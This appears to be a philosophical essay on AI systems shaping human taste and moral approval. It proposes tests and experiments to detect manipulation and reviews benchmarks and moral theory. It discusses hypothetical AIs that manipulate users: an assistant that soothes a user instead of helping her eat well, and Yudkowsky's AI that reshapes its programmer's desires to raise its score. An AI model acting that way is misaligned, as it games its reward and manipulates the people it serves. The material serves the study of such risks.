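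If the quality of music is response-dependent, the teacher may have no independent standard to pass on. Carlsmith's argument suggests she can still differ from a poultry-keeper, because there are facts about what the music contains and how she treats the student.

### Six tests of cultivation

A good teacher replays part of a symphony and points out that the opening melody has come back in the basses. The student comes to like the piece because she hears something that is in it. One test of cultivation is whether the influence works by *drawing attention to features of the object*. A bribe fails this test, but the test can still admit manipulation. A wine merchant with a cellar full of oaky wine could pass it by teaching his customers to notice oak and never mentioning acidity, since the wine really does taste of oak. The test also excludes too much, because a child who hears string quartets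 at dinner every night, with no commentary, may learn to follow them as well as any student.

Another possibility is that cultivated taste *survives disclosure*. If a taste disappears when a person learns how she got it, it probably depended on her ignorance. The music student would hardly mind learning that her teacher chose the most appealing pieces first. But the subscribers who receive a daily pun might also keep laughing after learning everything about the program. Genuine learning can fail the test too. A student who discovers that her parents paid the teacher to praise her might be too angry to listen to Mozart for a year, even though she had learned to hear more in him.

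Endorsing an influence beforehand, as the student does by enrolling, may not be enough to make it acceptable, though many people would say it is. Derek, the reluctant poet, endorses his ambition beforehand, but he would hate the life. Other people have no earlier view to consult. Carlsmith points out that a young child may not yet be the kind of person who would approve or disapprove of learning to share, so parents can't avoid shaping her by asking what she wants. Callard's student is in between, since her dissatisfaction with her present taste shows that she wants it to change, but not exactly how.

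Asking whether she endorses the change afterwards is a worse test, because every vampire endorses having become one. Lawyers and policymakers use a similar criterion when they ask whether a measure makes people better off by their own judgement. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this criterion gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Someone who is glad she had children might have been equally glad of a life without them.

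A person's taste can change without anyone trying to change it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms to fit what she can get. The social theorist Jon Elster took the fable as the starting point for his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). A streaming service with few operas could similarly lead listeners to gradually stop wanting opera, and their satisfaction with the service would then partly result from the gaps in its catalogue.

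An assistant might also encourage someone to settle for less. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to keep good habits, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content.

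A more demanding test is whether the influence sharpens discrimination rather than simply raising approval. After a term of lessons, the student should be able to tell a careful performance from a careless one, and she will probably like some recordings less than before. The Kinkade experiment had a similar result, since more viewing lowered people's liking for Kinkade but not for the other painter. But a heavy smoker may be able to tell a dozen brands of cigarette apart, and no test of discrimination would detect the harm to his lungs. Some good changes also involve no new discrimination, as when a listener who used to find hymns too plain learns to relax and enjoy them.

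Lewis's poultry-keeper suggests a final test, that the shaper should *not gain from the direction of the change*. A teacher who earns the same salary whether her class ends up loving Bach or Bartók has little reason to steer them towards anything but what she thinks is good. But the test is not decisive. A concert pianist who teaches children to love the piano is creating her own future audience, and she may be an excellent teacher. A father who sincerely believes in dying for one's country gains nothing from his son's death, but he may still be teaching the boy something terrible. Gain is more worrying when the shaper can find out which direction benefits them and adjust to it, as a feed that learns from clicks does constantly and a piano teacher rarely can.

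A person's endorsement is the weakest evidence that their taste has improved, though their consent and freedom to leave still matter to whether someone has wronged them. The tests of attention, disclosure, discrimination and gain are all imperfect, but they give wrong results in different cases, so a system that fails several of them deserves more suspicion than one that fails only one.

They also help with the daily puns, where it earlier seemed impossible to say what had gone wrong. If after a year the subscribers laugh more at clever puns and less at lazy ones, the program has taught them something. If they laugh more at everything, including puns whose second meaning doesn't fit the sentence, it has only made them easier to amuse.

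### Measurements a developer could run

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. Write θ₀, θ₁ and so on for her successive cognitive states over H steps, π for the system's policy and π₀ for a policy of doing nothing. The system influences her if

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π₀),

which means that using the system changes how likely she is to follow each possible path.

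A developer cannot observe the same listener both with and without the system, but can randomly assign some listeners to go without it. Suppose users' liking for string quartets rises from 4.0 to 6.0 out of 10 over a year, while the control group's rises from 4.0 to 4.5. The system then accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.0 points. This measures how much the system influenced people, not whether the influence was good. The control group will also hear music recommended by other companies' systems, so the comparison is with ordinary life, not with a life free of influence.

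*Ratings of unheard works* say more about the kind of influence. If users like only the quartets the service has played to them, repetition is the likely cause. If they also like quartets that are new to them, they may have learned to follow quartets, or they may just have become used to the sound. To separate these, the developer can mix in spoiled copies, for instance with some of the bars in the wrong order, and calculate

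d′ = z(share of originals liked) − z(share of spoiled copies liked),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. Psychologists use d′ to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The figures below are invented.

| Listeners | Like the originals | Like the spoiled copies | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the service | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
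| After a year, if it taught them to listen | 80% | 35% | 1.23 |
| After a year, if it only raised their approval | 80% | 75% | 0.17 |

Approval of the originals rises by 30 points in both cases, so a company that recorded only that approval couldn't tell the two outcomes apart. The method also requires the developer to spoil a work in a way that anyone can describe. This is easy to do by changing the order of the bars, but a loss of charm is hard to describe. Some listeners may also prefer the scrambled version, and the developer would have no grounds for calling them wrong.

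*Delayed ratings after a break* would help to detect habit and attachment. After a month without the service, a liking that rested on daily routine should fade more than the ability to notice when a melody returns. The developer should ask how much people enjoy the music as well as whether they miss it, because in the month-long chatbot trial missing the chatbot and enjoying it moved in opposite directions. During the break, listeners could have access to a full catalogue, including operas chosen for beginners. If many of them take to opera, their earlier lack of interest was probably an adaptation to what the service offered.

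In a *disclosure trial*, the developer would tell a random half of the users what the recommender was rewarded for and how their listening had changed, then ask all users to rate the same recordings. Some people would be annoyed by the disclosure and mark everything down, so the recordings should include music the service had never promoted. If the informed users give lower ratings only to the promoted music, people's liking for it probably depended on not knowing why they kept hearing it.

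Testing whether a recommender shapes taste for someone's gain requires changing who profits. A developer could train two copies of the recommender, one rewarded when people play one label's recordings and the other when they play a rival's. If each audience comes to prefer the label its copy favoured, the reward determined which way their taste moved. The developer would need to tell volunteers in general terms that the service might try to influence them, which could make them more guarded than ordinary users.

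### What researchers have measured so far

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives, including avoiding value manipulation. In each of the 500 tests of this behaviour, a simulated user states an unusual value, such as a strong preference for palindromes, and faces a choice between that value and an ordinary benefit such as money. For instance, the user might want the flat with the palindromic number although another is cheaper. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit instead of helping with the choice on the user's own terms.

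The average score was 42.1%, the highest of the six behaviours. Meta's models averaged 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%. Anthropic's models averaged 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, though they did best across all six behaviours combined. The newest models in the test are from the summer of 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scored the answers. To check its scores, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, o3's agreement with the people's average score was 0.58, while the typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. Understandably, people seem to have different ideas of what counts as manipulation here. A friend who says "the other flat would save you a lot of money" is giving useful information, and would be manipulative only if she kept pressing the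 point or hid something. Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately chose odd values to keep moral and political disputes out of the scores. They also used simulated users and a single exchange, so the benchmark measures whether a model pushes users to change their values, not whether anyone's values change.

One test in the benchmark is closer to the music teacher's work. The simulated user, typically a student, asks for help working out an answer without being told it. The average score was 33.5%, and a typical reply explained in detail and then gave the answer anyway.

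In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others got suggestions from a language model set up to argue for one side. Those who got suggestions were more likely to take the model's side in their posts, and their opinions in a survey afterwards had shifted the same way.

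Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with more than 2,500 people, found the same kind of shift on other social issues. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Reading similar arguments as plain text moved people less than writing with the assistant did, so the content of the arguments can't explain the whole effect. Warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the influence. This makes disclosure trials hard to interpret, because an opinion that survives a warning may be well founded, or the warning may not have undone the influence.

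Style can shift as well. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. The experiment compared only what people wrote, so it doesn't show whether their taste in writing had changed. To find that out, the researchers would have to bring the participants back weeks later, without the assistant, and ask which of two unfamiliar passages they preferred.

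## Cruelty that everyone approves: response-dependent theories of moral value

Nobody is worse off when a student learns to love string quartets, but others can suffer when people come to approve of cruelty. Suppose someone puts a drug in the water supply that stops everybody from disapproving of cruelty. The next day, people kick dogs for fun and passers-by applaud. The dogs feel as much pain as they would have before. But if an act is wrong because people disapprove of it, the drug has made kicking dogs permissible, which almost nobody can believe.

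Philosophers use cases in which everyone approves of cruelty to argue against response-dependent theories of moral value. An AI system that could change what people approve of would make such cases less hypothetical.

### Theories that base morality on feeling

Sentimentalism is the view that moral values depend on feelings such as approval and anger, and Hume is its best-known defender. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he asks readers to examine a wilful murder. He says they will find motives, passions and a death, but won't find the vice until they look inside themselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. He compares vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold. For Hume, a feeling counts only if the person sets aside her own interests and considers how someone's character affects the people around him, so a soldier can admire a brave enemy. This requirement doesn't help against the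 drug, because the applauding passers-by may be impartial.

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing a thing to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value smoking. The ideal conditions require imagining the thing as fully as possible, so someone judging whether it is good to kick dogs would have to imagine vividly what it is like for the dog. Some people drugged into approving of the kicking might then recoil, but if the drug were strong enough, they would imagine the pain and still approve. Lewis accepted that values depend on what people happen to be like, and remarked that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze.

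Jesse Prinz goes further in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). On his theory, an act is wrong relative to an observer who has a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as anger or guilt about it. The same act can be wrong relative to one person and not another. Kicking dogs in the drugged town would be wrong relative to us, but not relative to the people who live there. Prinz can accept this result, but he then has to say that nobody in the town is making a moral mistake.

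### Blackburn's reply that everyone has deteriorated

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn is also a sentimentalist, but he thinks the drug objection misunderstands the view. On his account, a person who says that kicking dogs is wrong is expressing her opposition to it, not reporting that she or her neighbours oppose it. When she considers the drugged town, she judges what happens there by the attitudes she has now, and she condemns it. Blackburn says that if everybody came to approve of cruelty, they would have deteriorated, but cruelty would not have become permissible.

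He uses feelings to explain what moral thinking is, but holds that they rarely explain why a particular act is wrong. Parents have to look after their children because the children need it and usually nobody else will. A father who stops caring about his daughter still has that duty, just as a man who stops caring about a debt still owes the money. If the father's neighbours admire him for neglecting her, the situation is worse.

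Some rules do depend on attitudes. Blackburn imagines a community where people take offence at getting a gift in return for their own. Giving one in return would be wrong there, but it would be fine if people felt differently. A developer could use this contrast to test a chatbot's moral advice. If she describes the same neglected child in a town that condemns neglect and in one that admires it, the chatbot should judge the neglect the same way both times, but its advice about giving gifts in return should change with how people in the town feel about them.

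On Blackburn's account, the drugged townspeople can express their attitudes too, and they will say that we are squeamish and that they have improved. Blackburn can answer that they are wrong, and that anyone who calls both sides equally right is taking a moral position he rejects. This is a good answer to whether the drug makes cruelty permissible, but it gives people no way to find out whether their own attitudes have already deteriorated.

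### Why morality fails Wright's test

If moral value worked like colour, we could exclude the drugged townspeople as unsuitable judges. Wright's test for response-dependence shows why excluding them is hard in the moral case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example is the judgement that a man called Jones made a culpably insensitive remark. A good judge would study Jones's motives and the consequences he could have foreseen. She would make no mistakes of logic or non-moral fact, consider everything morally relevant, and give the matter her full attention. She would also have to be a "morally-suitable subject", with the right principles or sentiments.

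The last requirement, that the judge have the right moral sentiments, breaks two of Wright's conditions. Nobody can tell who has those sentiments without already knowing something about which acts are wrong, so the description of the judge assumes what her judgement was supposed to settle. The requirement also guarantees that she judges correctly, which makes the equation trivial. The requirement to consider everything morally relevant may be circular too, since deciding that a dog's pain is relevant is already a moral judgement.

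Without these requirements, the drugged townspeople count as qualified judges again, since they know that the dog is in pain, reason well and are paying attention. A rule against drugged judges would exclude them, but it wouldn't exclude a people whose upbringing had made them cruel over several centuries.

Wright concludes that comparing wrongness with colour or shape doesn't help to explain morality. A thing's shape affects much else about it, such as how it moves and what it fits into, and evolution can help to explain why people see shapes accurately. Wright finds no comparable account of how people would detect moral facts.

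### Merited responses and present responses

John McDowell and David Wiggins both compare values with colours, but they change the comparison to deal with bad judges. A red thing causes people to see it as red, whereas in McDowell's view a cruel act *merits* disapproval. Wiggins similarly requires that the response be appropriate. On both views, kicking dogs still merits disapproval after the drug has stopped everyone from disapproving. D'Arms and Jacobson make the same point about amusement.

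As Wright complained, one needs a moral view to say which responses an act merits. McDowell and Wiggins accept this circularity because they aren't trying to define moral words in non-moral terms. But a developer couldn't use their account to work out whose approval to train on.

*Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (Ross and Turner 2005) sets out and rejects another of Blackburn's objections. McDowell thinks that people with the right moral sensibility perceive the cruelty of an act in something like the way they perceive colours. Blackburn argues that, on this view, a boarding-school bully who "just sees" that teasing a shy new boy is fine can dismiss his critics as blind. Ross and Turner, who generally side with Blackburn in this debate, answer that upbringing forms a person's sensibility and that further training can change it. A listener who hears jazz as noise can learn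 to hear more in it, and the bully can learn to see what is wrong with teasing.

Ross and Turner's reply shows that McDowell's theory doesn't protect the bully from criticism, but the reply doesn't distinguish good training from bad, since the drug also changes people's sensibilities. Jaffro's (2014) objection to the comparison with colour, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, may help a little. Jaffro argues that a responsible person judges values in light of many moral considerations, whereas seeing a colour is just an effect that the object has on the viewer. If so, one can ask a drugged onlooker what she considered, and she may reveal that she ignored the dog. But if she mentions its pain and says that it doesn't matter, the disagreement remains.

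The other reply is rigidification, which would tie wrongness to our present disapproval, so a drug that changed our responses tomorrow would not change what is wrong. But rigidification would also have let a slave-owning society treat its own responses as the standard and count the abolition of slavery as a mistake. Any cruelty that people tolerate today would become right by definition. Lewis thought that rigidifying made the worry harder to express without removing it, since we can still say that we might have been different and used the word "value" in the same way.

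### The AI that wants its programmer to want iron

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes a machine that would have a reason to administer something like the drug. He imagines programmers who give an AI the principle "Do what I want." Suppose the AI assigns the following scores, where X and Y are any two things a programmer might want.

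| The programmer's desire | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| Strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

The programmer starts out weakly wanting X, which is hard to get. The AI can score 20 by working hard to make X, or 60 by changing her so that she strongly wants Y and then producing plenty of it. If Y is iron atoms, which are very stable, the AI fills the world with iron and the programmer gets exactly what she now wants. Real-time reward gives a feed the same incentive to convert Bob.

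Yudkowsky argues that simple repairs fail. If the programmers tell the AI to ignore how strongly she wants things, it can still raise its score by changing what she wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores 1 if she gets what she wants and 0 otherwise, and that it has a 70% chance of producing X and a 99.9% chance of producing iron. Making her want iron instead of X raises its expected score from 0.7 to 0.999. If the programmers forbid the AI to change her at all, it can't talk to her, because talking to people changes them. If they forbid particular ways of changing her, it has a reason to look for ways they overlooked.

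One commenter on the essay proposed defining the programmer's values by what was true of her before the AI started running. That would remove the incentive, but the AI would keep serving wishes she might have outgrown, a problem Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in.

Yudkowsky explains the flaw by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator computes 2 + 3, and it can get this wrong. The other calculator computes what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct, whether that is 5 or 5,000. An AI that aims only to match people's desires to the world is like the second calculator, since any desire will do as long as the world satisfies it.

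He thinks people are like the first. They ask how to keep their friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things, rather than what they will end up wanting. On this view, "right" names that fixed question, even though nobody could write it out in full. An act that hurts people is a bad answer to it whatever anyone comes to feel. This is close to Blackburn's point that neglecting a child is wrong because of the child, not because of our feelings about her.

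The question exists only in people's minds, which makes the task difficult for an AI's designers. They want the AI to work out what the question is and answer it, but telling it to "give people whatever answer they accept" would recreate the second calculator.

Another commenter objected that people do sometimes choose to change their desires, as ascetics do when they learn to live simply. Few people would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Someone replied that these people change only what they want as a means and keep their deeper aims. That may be right, but the pill also raises no problem because the taste of juice concerns only the drinker, and if she enjoys it, she can't be wrong that it tastes good. People who enjoy kicking dogs can still be wrong to approve of it, because the dog suffers.

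### Toby Ord's questions about whose values and when

The philosopher Toby Ord had summarized Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it again makes the answer depend on what a person would do. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Ord then asked where the fixed question comes from. If each person has her own, is it the one she has now or the one she would have after hearing the best arguments? If her values change later, did she mean something different by "should" before, or was she mistaken at one of the two times?

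Ord's example is Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure but would care about everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that when Mary asks what she should do, her question includes her openness to such arguments, so "should" refers to what she would value after hearing them. On this view, arguments and new facts can improve her values, but a drug can't, because she could reject that way of changing as wrong.

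This distinction is less secure than it looks. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded him using only true facts. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't trust some AIs to tell him true facts but would trust others to give him drugs. A system that chooses which truths someone hears, and in what order, might lead her to almost any view. He also conceded that hearing arguments in a different order might leave the same person with different settled values, and that choosing the order would itself be a moral judgement.

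Ord raised a further problem about gradual change. Suppose a woman at twenty would approve of the values she will have at forty, and at forty she will approve of the values she will have at sixty. But at twenty she would be appalled by the values she will have at sixty. The fixed question must therefore use her standards at one of these ages or include a rule for moving between them.

### Extrapolated volition

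Yudkowsky (2004) had already tried to state such a rule in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and then act only where these improved wishes agree.

His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. A harder case is Fred's wish to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to because Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he became more like the person he hopes to be, the wish would horrify him, so it isn't part of his volition.

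The method relies on Fred's own hopes instead of correct moral principles, so it avoids Wright's objection that any description of a good judge already takes a moral view. But if a man wishes he were more ruthless, the AI's extrapolated version of him will be more ruthless. Yudkowsky relies partly on other people's wishes to counter this problem, but the drug would remove that protection because it changes everyone. An AI that consulted humanity only once, before the drug, would be safe from its effects but might keep today's mistakes, while one that kept consulting people might follow them into cruelty.

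Yudkowsky acknowledges that a person's extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls spread, or may contradict one another, which he calls muddle. They may also be so distant from her present wishes that she couldn't understand them even if someone explained them. He would let distant wishes stop an action more easily than start one. Even so, when nobody today can understand a wish, it is hard to tell whether it comes from wisdom or from a mistake in the program.

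The programmers must also write the first version of the procedure. They can use it to work out what better procedure people would prefer, but the result depends on the version they started with. They must decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky starts with all living humans, who can decide later whether to include chimpanzees. If the procedure has several stable results, the programmers' choices may determine which one humanity gets.

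Yudkowsky considers letting a trusted person, whom he calls the Last Judge, review the AI's result and approve or cancel it. But he doubts that the past should have a veto over the future. Someone from America in 1800 would be horrified by much of America in 2000, including marriages between black and white people. A Last Judge who recoiled from the AI's result might be reacting as she would, or might be seeing a real disaster. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have solved this problem.

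### Anchoring AI to aspirations

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in the machine-learning workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would rely much less on what people want, arguing that present approval is a bad guide because many people approve of harmful things. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that around 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Nobody was drugged into these views, but a chatbot trained to reflect local approval would still learn to go along with beatings and bribes.

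Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no amount of approval can override. The AI should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, using only accurate, honest and lawful means. Beyond this minimum, it can adapt to local customs and reasonable differences, such as how much weight people give to family or the environment. Kazeev and Phan describe the standard as a statement of what people, on reflection, hope for from AI, rather than what they reward in the moment.

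They treat honesty as a limit rather than one goal among others, because an AI that aims only at good results would learn to lie for people's benefit. It might exaggerate a treatment's chances of working so that patients keep taking it. They see this as the counterpart of sycophancy, in which the AI deceives people to please them rather than to help them. The floor would rule out such lies, whereas extrapolated volition could permit them if idealised people would endorse them.

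Critics could say that the floor merely reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan accept that they argue from within a tradition but reply that each part of the floor depends on something other than approval. Accuracy depends on reality, competence on outcomes, honesty on what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. The drug would not change most of these standards.

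It would also leave most cruelty above the floor. An AI could help someone plan an afternoon of kicking dogs accurately, competently and honestly, and also lawfully if the drugged town had repealed its laws against cruelty. Kazeev and Phan note that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. Accuracy gives some protection, since an honest AI would have to tell a parent that beatings damage children, but none against people who know about the damage and don't mind. The paper keeps separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but the four standards don't explain where those limits should lie. Kazeev and Phan also write that values such as those about gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated", so the developer would again be counting approval on the questions where the drug does its harm.

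### What the danger counts against

The story of the iron-loving programmer shows that an AI can score well by changing the desires it is meant to satisfy. To refute a theory of morality, we have to add that a world full of iron would not become good just because she had come to want it. The drug objection already relied on a similar conviction. A more realistic way of changing people's approval makes the danger more urgent, but it gives Prinz no new reason to abandon his theory, and it is no objection to Blackburn, who shares the conviction.

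Even if some response-dependent theory is true, the difficulty of describing a suitable judge counts more heavily against using approval as a training target than against the theory itself. Suppose a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, and a decorator earns a pound for everyone who says that a wall is red. He could paint the wall or hand out red-tinted glasses. The glasses wouldn't make the wall red, because they aren't normal conditions, but he would still be paid. His client could rewrite the contract to exclude them. A developer doesn't know how to write the equivalent contract for morality because, as Wright showed, nobody has described the suitable judge without taking a moral view.

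If moral facts are independent of anyone's responses, response-dependent theories are false whether or not judges can be drugged, and drugging the judges spoils only the evidence about moral facts, as it would with the bridge. This eases the philosophical worry but doesn't help a developer much, because she can't test moral facts the way she could load-test a bridge and still has to consult people.

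Whichever view is right, then, she still needs raters whom her system hasn't influenced, and on moral questions she should ask for their reasons as well as their verdicts. If later raters approve of something that earlier ones condemned, she can ask what the later ones have noticed. This check is imperfect, since an AI could choose which facts people notice, and some moral progress may involve no new facts. But opponents of slavery could point to what enslaved people suffered and to slave owners' false claims about them. The drugged townspeople can't point to anything similar, because they learned nothing about dogs from the drug.
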